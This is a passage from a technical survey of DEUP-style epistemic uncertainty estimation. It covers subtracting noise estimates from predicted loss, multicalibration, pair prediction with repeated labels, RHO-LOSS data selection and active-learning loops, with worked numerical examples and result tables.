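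A common repair adds a reward for spread, with a weight λ that the designer chooses. If λ is too small, the network still always reports certainty, and if λ is too large, it remains uncertain even with unlimited data. In a simulation with 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the reported uncertainty depended heavily on λ. The entropy of the learned Q, on a scale with a maximum of about 10, was 0 when λ was 0.00001, 4.9 when λ was 0.1, and 8.2 when λ was 10. The underlying difficulty is that the data contain coin tosses but no examples of the correct Q.

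This result does not apply to DEUP's error predictor, which is trained on observed losses. Suppose that the main predictor gives a fair coin a 70% chance of heads. Its squared error is 0.09 for heads and 0.49 for tails, which averages to 0.29, and an error predictor that returns anything else will fit held-out losses less well. Subtracting the noise of 0.25 leaves 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between the forecast and the true probability. Bengs and colleagues use the phrase "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction" for the networks they criticise, but they describe DEUP separately, as a "meta-learner", and their theorems do not cover it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* notes that a single fixed model's own Bayesian estimate of its excess loss is zero, but only because a single model cannot represent uncertainty about itself, and cites DEUP as a way to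 estimate that loss from outside the model.

Jain and colleagues gave a different reply, that DEUP's error predictor also takes account of the current training set. This answers a narrower objection from Bengs and colleagues, that a loss calculated from one outcome does not reflect how much the learner has already learned. If someone forecasts a fair coin from its frequency of heads in N tosses, the average excess loss is 0.25/N, so an error predictor fitted after 10 tosses would be badly out of date after 1,000. This matters only when the main predictor keeps learning.

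The objection has more force against the noise estimate, because with one outcome per input there is no observed target for the noise. But when Bengs and colleagues claim that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth", they mean a learner's beliefs, whereas excess loss has a true value that depends only on the predictor, the loss function and the distribution of outcomes. Two of the same authors, Waegeman and Hüllermeier, have since used excess loss as a standard in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), which scores uncertainty methods by how well they identify it on datasets where many people labelled each image.

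### Loss prediction and multicalibration

Under squared error, a forecast p for an event with two outcomes implies an expected loss of p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues use calibration to state exactly when an error predictor can improve on that estimate. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases that get a forecast of 30%, and likewise for other forecasts. A forecaster is multicalibrated if this also holds within many subgroups, such as people of a certain age and occupation.

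For squared loss, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, the argument rests on one identity:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the difference between the observed loss and the implied loss. The right side is the forecast's error multiplied by a number that anyone who sees the forecast can calculate. Predicting the first therefore means predicting the second. If e is the correct expected loss at x, averaging both sides over outcomes and rearranging gives the true probability:

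true probability = p + [ e − p(1 − p) ] / (1 − 2p)

For the earlier forecast of 0.3 with a loss of 0.29, the corrected forecast is 0.3 + 0.08/0.4 = 0.5. The correction becomes unreliable as p approaches 0.5, where the denominator is zero. The value of p at which this happens depends on the loss function, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a forecaster with several loss functions.

Their theorem turns the identity into bounds that hold for imperfect error predictors. An error predictor's advantage is how much it reduces the mean squared error in predicting losses, compared with the implied estimate. If an error predictor has an advantage of α, the forecasts have a multicalibration error of at least α/2. Conversely, if the forecasts have a multicalibration error of β, with each forecast's error weighted by 1 − 2p, there is an error predictor with an advantage of at least β².

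The groups the theorem covers depend on the error predictor's inputs. If it receives only the forecast, an advantage proves that the forecasts are not calibrated in the ordinary sense. If it also receives x, an advantage proves that they are not multicalibrated. If it reads the main network's hidden layers, as Yoo and Kweon's module does, those layers define the groups. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that when such a classifier finishes training, either its loss module adds little to the implied estimate or its forecasts can still be improved. Yoo and Kweon's results fit this conclusion. In classification, their module gained only 0.4 percentage points over entropy, which is the loss a forecast implies under log loss. The gains were 1.2 points in detection and 1.5 in pose estimation, where the networks' outputs do not imply an estimate of the full loss.

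Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on credit-default and bank-marketing data, with six kinds of classifier, four kinds of error predictor and 13 or 15 subgroups per dataset. Error predictors had a clear advantage over the poorly calibrated classifiers (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees) but a negligible one over the well-calibrated classifiers (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks), even within subgroups. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result to a loss that counts only wrong answers, and uses it to bound how well a classifier can choose which cases to decline.

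For DEUP, this means that a well-calibrated classifier may not need a separate error predictor. If its forecasts are multicalibrated for every group that an error predictor could distinguish, p(1 − p) is already about as good an estimate of expected squared error as the error predictor could learn, and

u(x) = p(1 − p) − a(x)

Inputs with the same forecast, such as the coin and the Swahili word at 0.5, then differ in u(x) only through the noise estimate.

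## Estimating the noise to subtract

Any error in the noise estimate carries over in full to u(x). At input A in the earlier example, the noise is 4 and the excess loss is 1. If a(x) is 25% too high, at 5, the estimated excess loss is 0, and if it is 25% too low, at 3, the estimate is 2, twice the true value. If a(x) is unrelated to the true noise, u(x) doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, however accurate the error predictor is.

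### Why one outcome per input is not enough

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose it predicts 50% for a large group of scans. In one scenario, every scan is ambiguous. In the other, half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. Under squared loss, the excess loss is zero in the first scenario and 0.25 in the second. If each scan appears only once and has one label, half the labels are positive in both scenarios, so collecting more scans doesn't help distinguish them.

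Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that one outcome per input cannot show how close a model's forecasts are to the true probabilities unless we make assumptions about those probabilities. The same is true of numerical outcomes. If they vary erratically from one input to the next, the cause could be noise around a smooth function or a noiseless function that is itself erratic.

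Smoothness is the usual assumption. Suppose that the outcomes y and y′ at two neighbouring inputs have the same noise variance σ² and that their true means differ by d. Then

½ E[ (y − y′)² ] = σ² + d²/2

If the true mean barely changes between neighbours, the last term is negligible and the neighbours serve as repeated measurements. If the mean changes quickly compared with the spacing of the data, the noise estimate includes structure that a better model could learn. Assuming little change between neighbours is reasonable for a temperature recorded every minute, but much less so for photographs, where two images with nearly identical pixels are rare.

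### Noise that is already known

Some processes have no noise. A deterministic computer simulation always returns the same outcome for the same input, so a(x) is zero and the error predictor's output is already an estimate of excess loss. The functions that Jain and colleagues optimised had no noise either.

In other cases, a laboratory knows the margin of error of its instruments, and Jain and colleagues suggest using that margin for a(x). The margin must first be converted to the scale of the loss. For example, if a thermometer is within 1 degree of the truth 95% of the time and its errors are Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 0.51, so a(x) under squared loss is about 0.26. This estimate covers only measurement error. If the temperature itself varies between occasions that have the same x, the true noise is higher, and u(x) will include the difference.

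### Repeated outcomes

When it is possible to observe K independent outcomes at the same input, their sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the noise under squared loss:

[ (y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_K − ȳ)² ] / (K − 1)

where ȳ is their average. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K corrects for the fact that outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With two outcomes, the formula becomes

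(y₁ − y₂)² / 2

This works because y₁ − y₂ equals (y₁ − μ) − (y₂ − μ). The two deviations are independent and each has variance σ², so the squared difference averages 2σ², and half of it averages σ². The true mean cancels out, and the main predictor doesn't appear in the formula, so its errors cannot affect the noise estimate. At input A, two outcomes match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ by 4 half the time, which gives 8. The average is 4, the correct noise variance. Dividing by K would give an average of 2, and the missing 2 would be counted as excess loss.

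A single pair gives a very rough estimate, so Jain and colleagues train a model by least squares to predict these values from x. The model averages over many pairs and also gives estimates at inputs with no repeats.

The repeats have to be independent. Suppose a laboratory measures both samples in one batch, and each batch shifts all its measurements by the same random amount. The shift cancels out of y₁ − y₂, so the noise estimate omits the variation between batches, and u(x) includes it as excess loss.

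Jain and colleagues demonstrate the method by adding Gaussian noise to their earlier Gaussian-process example. With noisy data, the process's variance missed even more of the regions where the fit was wrong. To estimate the noise, they drew a second outcome at each training input and fitted (y₁ − y₂)²/2 with a straight line to avoid overfitting. They then trained a second Gaussian process to predict the first one's errors, using extra held-out data from sparsely sampled regions, and subtracted the line from its predictions.

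The result was negative at some inputs, which the procedure allows because the two models are fitted separately. The demonstration shows how to carry out the subtraction, but it covers only a single one-dimensional function and gives no score for accuracy. The straight line also suits only noise that is constant or changes steadily with x.

Jain and colleagues recommend clipping negative values in practice, possibly with a smooth function. Clipping at zero makes the estimates too high on average. For example, if the true excess loss is zero and the estimate has a Gaussian error with standard deviation s, the clipped estimate averages about 0.4s. Clipping also gives every input with a negative estimate the same score, so their order is lost. A smooth function of the estimate u, such as log(1 + exp(u)), keeps the order but changes every value. Neither method corrects the errors that make estimates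 negative, so if many estimates in a region are far below zero, it makes more sense to check the two models there.

### Setting the noise to zero

If no noise estimate is available, Jain and colleagues suggest setting a(x) to zero. The result, u(x) = e(x), is an upper bound on the excess loss as long as the error predictor is accurate. This is a cautious choice for someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, because it can only overstate the model's reducible error.

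It is riskier for ranking inputs, because a noisy input can rank above one with more excess loss, as A did above B. An agent that uses this score to guide exploration can end up seeking outcomes that are merely random. Jain and colleagues therefore recommend it for ranking only when there is no reason to expect large differences in noise. They add that researchers already make this assumption whenever they use the total variance or entropy of a model's forecast to measure epistemic uncertainty.

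### When a fitted variance includes the excess loss

Many networks output a variance alongside their prediction and learn it with the Gaussian likelihood described in the previous section. Researchers often call this variance "aleatoric", so it may look like a ready-made a(x). But for a fixed prediction f(x), the variance that best fits held-out residuals is the expected squared error:

v(x) = σ² + (f(x) − μ)²

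The error predictor estimates exactly the same quantity, so with enough data

e(x) − v(x) = 0

at every input, however wrong the main predictor is. At input A, both are 5. With limited data the two models would disagree slightly, and u(x) would consist entirely of those disagreements.

Training the prediction and the variance together does not solve the problem. If the prediction reaches the true mean, the variance equals the noise, but there is no excess loss to find. If the prediction underfits, the variance includes the misfit, as in the straight-line example. If the network overfits its training data, the residuals are too small and the variance can fall below the noise.

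Jain and colleagues treated the fitted variance in their drug-combination experiment as total uncertainty. They note that repeated experiments would make it possible to subtract the noise.

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, provide a recent example of a variance fitted by likelihood. CUPID is a module that someone adds to a hidden layer of a trained network without changing the network itself. It outputs a variance and an altered version of the layer's features. The altered features pass through the rest of the network to give a second prediction, f′(x). The absolute difference between f(x) and f′(x) is CUPID's epistemic estimate. The variance, which is its aleatoric estimate, learns from the residuals y − f′(x), so its best-fitting value is

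σ² + (f′(x) − μ)²

Another part of the training objective keeps f′(x) close to f(x). If the original network is wrong at x, f′(x) will usually be wrong there too, and the estimated variance can include that error as well as the noise. Xu and Fan fit the variance to training data, so it could also be too low if the network has overfitted.

One CUPID experiment used a network trained to detect glaucoma in retinal photographs, and tested whether CUPID's two outputs were higher for images from other datasets. The scores below give the probability that a random image from the other dataset receives a higher value than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

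| Other dataset | Aleatoric output | Epistemic output |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 0.983 | 0.898 |
| ACRIMA (retinas) | 0.717 | 0.978 |
| PAPILA (retinas) | 0.379 | 0.877 |

Of the two outputs, the aleatoric one better detected everyday photographs. Xu and Fan explain that it is high for inputs that are both unpredictable and underrepresented in the training data. This fits the formula above, because underrepresentation is a source of epistemic uncertainty. But the evidence is indirect, because a network's output can take almost any value far from its training data. On PAPILA, the variance was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so it isn't a reliable measure of excess loss either.

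Xu and Fan also found that the variance identified misclassified glaucoma images better than the epistemic output did (0.870 against 0.769), and concluded that noise was the main source of uncertainty in that model. That conclusion doesn't follow if the variance includes both noise and excess loss. CUPID doesn't subtract its variance from a predicted loss, so the subtraction problem arises only if someone uses that variance as a(x) in DEUP.

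### How much data the subtraction needs

Suppose that the noise in some region is Gaussian with variance σ² = 1 and that the excess loss there is 0.1, one tenth of the noise. The squared error on one held-out outcome has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of

2σ⁴ + 4σ² × 0.1 = 2.4

If the noise is known, n held-out outcomes give an estimate of the excess loss with a standard error of √(2.4/n). For 0.1 to be two standard errors above zero,

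n = 4 × 2.4 / 0.1² = 960

If the noise is not known, it can be estimated from n independent pairs in the same region. Each value of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 has a variance of 2σ⁴ = 2. The two variances add up to 4.4, so

n = 4 × 4.4 / 0.1² = 1,760

That means 1,760 held-out outcomes and another 1,760 pairs, or 5,280 outcomes in total. The same calculation for other sizes of excess loss gives:

| Excess loss ÷ noise | Held-out outcomes if noise is known | Held-out outcomes if noise comes from as many pairs |
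|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 960 | 1,760 |
| 0.01 | 81,600 | 161,600 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because when the true excess loss is exactly two standard errors, the estimate exceeds that threshold only about half the time. For the estimate to exceed it about five times in six, the true excess loss has to be three standard errors, which requires 2,160 outcomes if the noise is known, and 3,960 outcomes plus the same number of pairs if it is not. The numbers also apply only to a single region where noise and excess loss are constant.

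Pairs are much more useful if both outcomes are held out, because we can then multiply their residuals:

(y₁ − f(x)) (y₂ − f(x))

The two outcomes are independent, so this product averages (μ − f(x))², which is the excess loss. It also equals the average of the two squared errors minus (y₁ − y₂)²/2, so it is DEUP's subtraction applied to a single pair. Its variance in the example is σ⁴ + 2σ² × 0.1 = 1.2, so 480 pairs are enough. These contain 960 outcomes, the same number needed when the noise is known. If repeated outcomes can be collected, it is therefore better to collect them at held-out inputs. A model trained on these products by least squares would estimate excess loss without a separate noise model.

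### Two labels for each input

The same formulas work for classification under squared loss. If an event has a true probability of p\*, the noise is p\*(1 − p\*), and two independent labels disagree with probability 2p\*(1 − p\*), so the noise is half the disagreement rate. In the X-ray example, having a second doctor independently label every scan is enough to tell the two cases apart. The doctors disagree on half of the scans if they are ambiguous, which gives a noise of 0.25, and on none if each scan is clear, which gives a noise of zero.

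Under log loss the noise is the entropy, and two labels per input are not enough to determine it. For example, suppose two groups of scans each have half of their labels positive. In the first, the true probability of a positive label is 0.1 for half the scans and 0.9 for the rest. In the second, 36% of the scans are fifty-fifty and the rest are certain, half positive and half negative. Two doctors labeling each scan would disagree on 18% of scans in both groups, but the average entropy is 0.325 in the first and 0.250 in the second. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that more labels per input make it possible to approximate the entropy to any accuracy. In their guarantee, halving the error takes roughly 2.6 times as many labels per input.

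Johnson and colleagues introduced pair prediction, which uses two labels per input to train a classifier that estimates its own error. They credit the DEUP paper with the earlier use of (y₁ − y₂)² for numerical outcomes. Their model learns to predict the first label, and then the second label given the first. The first label helps it predict the second only if the model's probabilities are wrong, because the label then contains information that the model lacks. Johnson and colleagues call this "cheating" and compare it to a student who copies only the answers they don't know.

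Let p(y | x) be the model's probability that the first label is y, and p(y | y, x) its probability that the second label is also y once it has seen the first. The estimated squared error of p(y | x) is

V(y | x) = p(y | x) [ p(y | y, x) − p(y | x) ]

For the clear X-rays, if the first label is "cast", the probability that the second is also "cast" rises from 0.5 to 1, so V = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the ambiguous ones, the probability stays at 0.5, so V is zero.

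The formula is correct if the model's forecasts for pairs are calibrated. The product p(y | x) p(y | y, x) is then the average of p\*² over the inputs the model cannot distinguish. Subtracting the square of the average p\* leaves the variance of p\* among those inputs, which is the average squared error of the forecast.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, in which at least 50 people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs. They treated the proportion of people who chose each label as the true probability. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table gives the predicted and actual squared error, summed over classes, for the better of their two networks, an ensemble of eight networks, and a method that assumes no noise and uses p(1 − p).

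| | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| No noise assumed | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate did not change. Pair prediction was accurate on average in both versions. But it has the same weakness as DEUP's subtraction, because V can be negative when the pair forecasts are poorly calibrated. This happened when the networks overfitted, and Johnson and colleagues added a penalty to discourage it.

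They also applied the method to a small language model that answered questions about the digits of π. There are many correct ways to state a digit, so a low probability for one sentence might mean only that other phrasings were available. The ratio p(y | x) / p(y | y, x) corrects for this. For a calibrated model, a ratio of 1 means p(y | x) is correct, and the average rate of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio. The bound usually held in the experiment, although some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

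Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to any number of labels. Their "higher-order" predictor outputs a mixture of probability distributions for each input. For the ambiguous X-rays, the mixture would contain only the fifty-fifty distribution, and for the clear ones it would be half "certainly a cast" and half "certainly not". The predictor is higher-order calibrated if each mixture matches the mix of true distributions across the inputs that receive it. The average entropy within the mixture then equals the average true noise of those inputs.

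This guarantee applies to groups. If a group contains both clear and blurred scans, every scan gets the group's average noise. Using that average as a(x) would overestimate the noise for the clear scans and underestimate it for the blurred ones, unless the predictor learned to separate them.

To calibrate an existing classifier, Ahdritz and colleagues group inputs with similar forecasts, collect several labels for each input, and use the observed label proportions as the group's mixture. On CIFAR-10H, the noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two improved them significantly. But their theorem requires more calibration data as the number of possible label combinations grows, and with ten classes that number rises from 55 for two labels per image to 92,378 for ten.

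Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied how many pairs it takes to check an uncertainty estimate for an event with two outcomes. Among inputs with the same model output, let q₁ be the probability that the first label is positive and q₂ the probability that both are. Then

total variance = q₁(1 − q₁)

noise = q₁ − q₂

epistemic variance = q₂ − q₁²

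For the ambiguous X-rays, q₂ is 0.25 and the noise is 0.25. For the clear ones, q₂ is 0.5 and the noise is zero. Ciosek and colleagues estimate q₁ and q₂ by regression after adding a small amount of random noise to the model's outputs, which makes both quantities vary smoothly. They prove that, with n pairs, the error in measuring miscalibration shrinks as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on 1/√n. Reducing this error to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as many pairs. They also use the estimated q₁ and q₂ to correct the model's forecast and its epistemic variance.

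All these methods need independent repeats, but some outcomes happen only once, such as a patient's health, an example from Ahdritz and colleagues. Asking a second doctor to read the patient's scan doesn't provide a second outcome. It shows how much doctors disagree about the scan, and the noise in the patient's recovery may be larger or smaller than that.

### A second model's loss as the noise estimate

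Another approach is to train a second model g for the same task and treat its loss as the noise. Averaged over outcomes, the noise cancels:

R(f, x) − R(g, x) = excess loss of f − excess loss of g

Subtracting g's expected loss from the main predictor's gives the correct excess loss if g is the Bayes predictor, and an estimate that is too low otherwise. At input B, the main predictor's expected loss is 2.5. If g predicts 11, its expected loss is 0.5, and the estimated excess loss is 2 instead of the true 2.25. If g predicts 14, its expected loss is 6.5, and the estimate is −4.

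*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner et al., 2022) uses this subtraction to choose training examples. Its method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small model on held-out data. At each step of the main training run, it draws a large random batch, scores each example by the main model's loss minus the small model's loss, and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. The reasoning is that an example is worth training on if the main model gets it wrong but a model trained on other data gets it right. A mislabelled example has a high loss under both models, so its score is low.

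They compared RHO-LOSS with random selection and with using each of the two losses alone. One version of CIFAR-10 had 10% of its labels randomly changed. Clothing-1M contains over a million images from the web, many with wrong labels. The final accuracies were:

| Examples chosen by | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed labels | Clothing-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 87% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest main-model loss | 90% | 28% | 65% |
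| Lowest small-model loss | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Highest difference (RHO-LOSS) | 91% | 91% | 72% |

Subtracting the second loss made little difference to the final accuracy when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, selecting by the main model's loss alone greatly reduced accuracy, and the subtraction more than made up for the drop. A rough noise estimate was enough. The small model for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate, yet RHO-LOSS needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. The method requires extra computation to train the second model, run it once over the whole training set, and run the main model on the candidates for each batch (*No Train No Gain*, 2023).

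These results support using a second model's loss to rank examples, but not to measure excess loss. In a test on handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.51 between the version of their score that takes the least compute and one that takes much more compute but is closer to their theory. The small model also has a high loss on rare kinds of input, because it was trained on few of them. RHO-LOSS therefore gives those inputs lower scores, which Mindermann and colleagues consider an advantage because rare inputs matter less to average accuracy. In DEUP, the small model's high loss on rare inputs would be a serious fault, because the noise estimate would include reducible error on inputs where the main predictor is also likely to have reducible error.

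A good second model makes the estimate much more precise, because both losses depend on the same outcome and most of the random variation cancels out of their difference. In the sample-size example, using the Bayes predictor as g would reduce the variance from 2.4 to 0.4 and the number of held-out outcomes needed from 960 to 160. But anyone who had such a model would use it instead of f to make predictions.

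Developers of language models use the same subtraction to choose training text. *ssToken* (2025) describes RHO-1, a method that makes a reference model by training the original model further on high-quality text for the task. RHO-1 then scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by the difference between the two models' losses and trains mainly on the tokens with high scores. The paper calls this difference "excess loss", but it matches DEUP's excess loss only if the reference model has learned the true distribution.

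## Keeping the error predictor valid as data grow

So far, the main predictor has stayed fixed while the error predictor learned to predict its losses. But one of DEUP's main uses is helping to decide which data to collect next. A chemist might test the drug pair with the highest estimated excess loss, add the result to the training set, retrain the model and choose again. Each retraining changes the main predictor, so the losses measured before it are out of date.

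### Why recorded losses go out of date

Suppose the main predictor returns 5 at an input P, where the outcome is always 9, so the squared error is 16. Once P and its outcome are in the training set, a flexible model will return about 9 there, and the error will fall to almost zero. An error predictor that had learned to map inputs to losses would still return about 16 at P, so a learner that selects inputs with high excess loss would keep choosing P.

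Measuring the loss at P again after retraining doesn't solve this. The result would be a training-set error, which is generally too low.

Expected loss depends on the training set D as well as the input x, so Jain and colleagues train the error predictor to estimate R(f_D, x), where f_D is the main predictor trained on D. The error predictor has to generalise to new training sets as well as new inputs, because the learner needs estimates for the latest main predictor before any held-out losses for that predictor are available.

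The new points also come from a different distribution. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this feedback covariate shift. For example, an engineer trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to design a protein with higher predicted fitness. The training data influence which inputs come next, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The paper's method constructs sets of plausible outcomes that contain the true one with at least a chosen probability, whatever regression model the engineer uses. It weights each example by how much more likely its input is under the design procedure than under the original sampling, so it needs both probabilities.

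Jain and colleagues expect an error predictor trained on losses from many training sets to be robust to this shift. Their approach doesn't need those probabilities, but it has no comparable guarantee and works only if the error predictor generalises well.

### Scoring each point before it joins the training set

A newly labelled point is held-out data until the main predictor trains on it. Jain and colleagues measure its loss before then, so the learner doesn't have to set aside any labels permanently.

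The learner could test every earlier version of the main predictor on each new point, since none of them trained on it. The first new point would give one loss, the second two, and so on, so 50 new points would give 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 losses. But the learner would have to store all 50 versions, and the error predictor would need a whole dataset as part of its input, which could lead to overfitting. Jain and colleagues therefore test only the current main predictor on each point, which gives 50 losses. The other 1,225 losses would add less information than losses on 1,225 new points, because all 1,275 would come from the same 50 outcomes.

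New data can also arrive without anyone choosing them, as with the stock-ranking model, which Sanderink (2026) tests over 109 monthly periods in *When Alpha Breaks*. The model ranks the stocks in each new month before that month joins its training set. According to *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, the error predictor starts at the 20th month, and the ranking model's training data stop 90 days before the month it ranks. The outcomes are returns over the following 20 to 90 trading days, so without a gap some training outcomes would overlap with the held-out ones.

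When the learner chooses which points to test, its choices affect what the error predictor learns. Suppose three candidates have the same input features for the error predictor and a true value of 10, and the main predictor returns 8, 10 and 12. Their average squared error is 8/3, but a learner that always tests the candidate with the highest prediction will record a loss of 4. The error predictor will then be about right for the kind of point this learner chooses, but too high on average for the others.

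### Features that describe the training set

In place of the whole dataset, Jain and colleagues give the error predictor a few numbers that describe how the current training set relates to x. They call these stationarizing features, and choose from four:

- the input x itself
- the logarithm of an estimate of the training data's density at x
- the logarithm of the posterior spread at x, which can come from a different model than the main predictor
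- a bit that is 1 if x is in the training set and 0 if it isn't

The relationship between these features and the loss should change much less as the training set grows than the relationship between x and the loss. When P joins the training set, the density at P rises and the spread falls, so the error predictor can lower its estimate without any new losses. In the coin forecast from the discussion of Bengs and colleagues, for example, the average excess loss after N tosses is 0.25/N, and a posterior variance for the probability of heads shrinks at about the same rate. The rule "excess loss equals posterior variance" therefore works about as well after 1,000 tosses as after 10.

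Each feature leaves out some information. Density, for example, doesn't reflect the total number of examples, because it always integrates to one. A thousand examples spread evenly over a range have the same density as ten, even though a model trained on the thousand will usually be much more accurate.

The bit that marks training points is 0 for every new point when it is scored, so it is useful only if the error predictor also trains on some training-set errors. Jain and colleagues suggest including these errors to teach the predictor that uncertainty is low at training points. That makes sense when the function has no noise, but it can be wrong when there is noise. If a network has memorised the outcome 13 at input A, where the true mean is 11, its training error is zero but its excess squared loss is (13 − 11)² = 4.

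Posterior spread is least reliable under misspecification. For the straight line fitted to a curve, the posterior variance is about 0.0009 both at x = 0 after 100 examples and at x = 1 after 400, but the excess loss is 0.111 in the first case and 0.444 in the second. An error predictor that receives only the spread must give the same estimate for both. Adding x to its inputs would let it distinguish them.

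None of these features can reveal the kind of market regime change described earlier. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* tested whether combining the predicted errors of all stocks on a given day could identify days when the ranking would fail. The combined score ranked a random bad day above a random good one about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor based mainly on the model's recent ranking accuracy reached 72%. Refitting the error predictor every month helps only once losses from the new market conditions are available.

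### The complete loop

At the start, the learner has no record of past losses. Jain and colleagues create one with their Algorithm 2, which uses the folds described earlier. The algorithm calculates the features from the same data that trained each temporary main predictor, so that the features match the predictor that made the errors.

This reduces the problem caused by training the temporary predictors on less data than the final one. In a correctly specified linear model, halving the data roughly doubles both the average excess loss and the posterior variance, so the relationship between them stays the same. If the model is misspecified, the posterior variance still roughly doubles, but part of the excess loss doesn't change, so the relationship holds less well.

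Algorithm 3 then repeats these steps:

1. Train the main predictor, and any density or spread models, on the current training set.
2. Train the error predictor on all recorded pairs of features and losses.
3. Calculate u(x) = e(x) − a(x) for the candidates and choose one or more to label.
4. Observe the outcomes, then record each point's current features and the current main predictor's loss.
5. Add the points to the training set and return to step 1.

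Here are two rounds with invented numbers. There is no noise, so a(x) is zero. The only feature is the posterior variance V, and the error predictor is e = kV. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses V and the loss L directly instead of their logarithms. Least squares over the recorded pairs gives

k = Σ VL / Σ V²

Algorithm 2 has supplied two pairs, (V = 1, L = 2) and (V = 2, L = 4), so k starts at 10/5 = 2. The learner always tests the candidate with the highest predicted loss.

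| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: prediction | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Round 1: posterior variance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 1: predicted loss | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Round 2: prediction | 9 | 8.5 | 6 |
| Round 2: posterior variance | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Round 2: predicted loss | 0 | 2.07 | 4.14 |

In round 1 the learner tests P and observes 9. The current main predictor returned 5, so the learner records V = 3 and L = 16, and only then adds P to the training set. The new value of k is

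(2 + 8 + 48) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 58/14 ≈ 4.14

After retraining, the main predictor is correct at P and the variance there is zero. Q is close to P, so its variance also falls. R is far away and its variance doesn't change, but its predicted loss doubles because the large error at P has raised k.

The learner therefore tests R in round 2. It observes 7, and the main predictor had returned 6, so it records V = 1 and L = 1. This lowers k to 59/15, or about 3.93, for round 3.

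If the learner had retrained before scoring P, it would have recorded V = 0 and L = 0. That pair adds nothing to either sum, so k would have stayed at 2 and the error of 16 would not have changed the error predictor.

### Which features helped

Jain and colleagues tested different sets of features in two experiments. In one, the learner started with six points and searched for 50 rounds for the maximum of a one-dimensional function with many local peaks. The main predictor was a neural network, the error predictor was a Gaussian process, and the posterior spread came from another Gaussian process fitted to the same data. They compared the highest value each version had found by round 40, over five runs.

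The input x alone was not enough. Adding stationarizing features improved the search, and including x along with them could help further. Once the error predictor had the posterior spread, adding the density and the bit did not change how many points the learner had to test. The training set grows in this experiment, but the experiment measures the success of the whole search, so a better result could come from more accurate error estimates or from estimates that happened to encourage useful exploration.

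In searches with more dimensions, adding x to the error predictor's inputs made the results worse because the predictor overfitted to x. This is unsurprising, since the recorded losses covered the space more thinly. The one-dimensional search began with 24 losses, four for each initial point. A ten-dimensional search that began with 20 points had 80 losses, too few to put one in each of the 1,024 regions created by halving every dimension.

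The other experiment used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A neural network estimated the density of the training images. The posterior spread came from DUE, which combines a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted uncertainty and the classifier's actual loss on the SVHN images, for ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50.

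| Inputs to the error predictor | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Density, spread and bit | 0.426 | 0.465 |
| Density and spread | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| Density and bit | 0.403 | 0.421 |
| Spread and bit | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Image, density and spread | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| Image alone | 0.352 | 0.376 |

The main results table in Jain and colleagues' paper labels the 0.426 result for ResNet-18 as using only density and spread. The appendix attributes that result to all three features, including the bit, and gives 0.419 for density and spread alone. The main table's label is probably a mistake, because the appendix's description of the training procedure also includes the bit. The difference of 0.007 matters little for ResNet-18, since it is smaller than the ±0.009 margin reported for 0.426. The bit matters more for ResNet-50, where it adds 0.018 and the margins are only ±0.002 and ±0.003.

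The SVHN images are all unseen, so the bit has the same value for each and can't rank them directly. Any benefit must come from training, where the bit lets the error predictor treat errors on seen and unseen images differently.

Adding the image to density and spread lowered the correlation for both classifiers, probably because an image contains thousands of numbers, and an error predictor can learn patterns in CIFAR-10 photographs that don't apply to house numbers. Density and spread are less specific to particular objects.

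This experiment tests whether the features transfer from temporary classifiers trained on eight classes to a final one trained on ten. It doesn't involve a learner that adds points round after round. The evidence for that setting comes mostly from searches on small synthetic functions, so it is still unclear which features would work best for a large network that learns continuously.

### When DEUP recalibrates posterior spread

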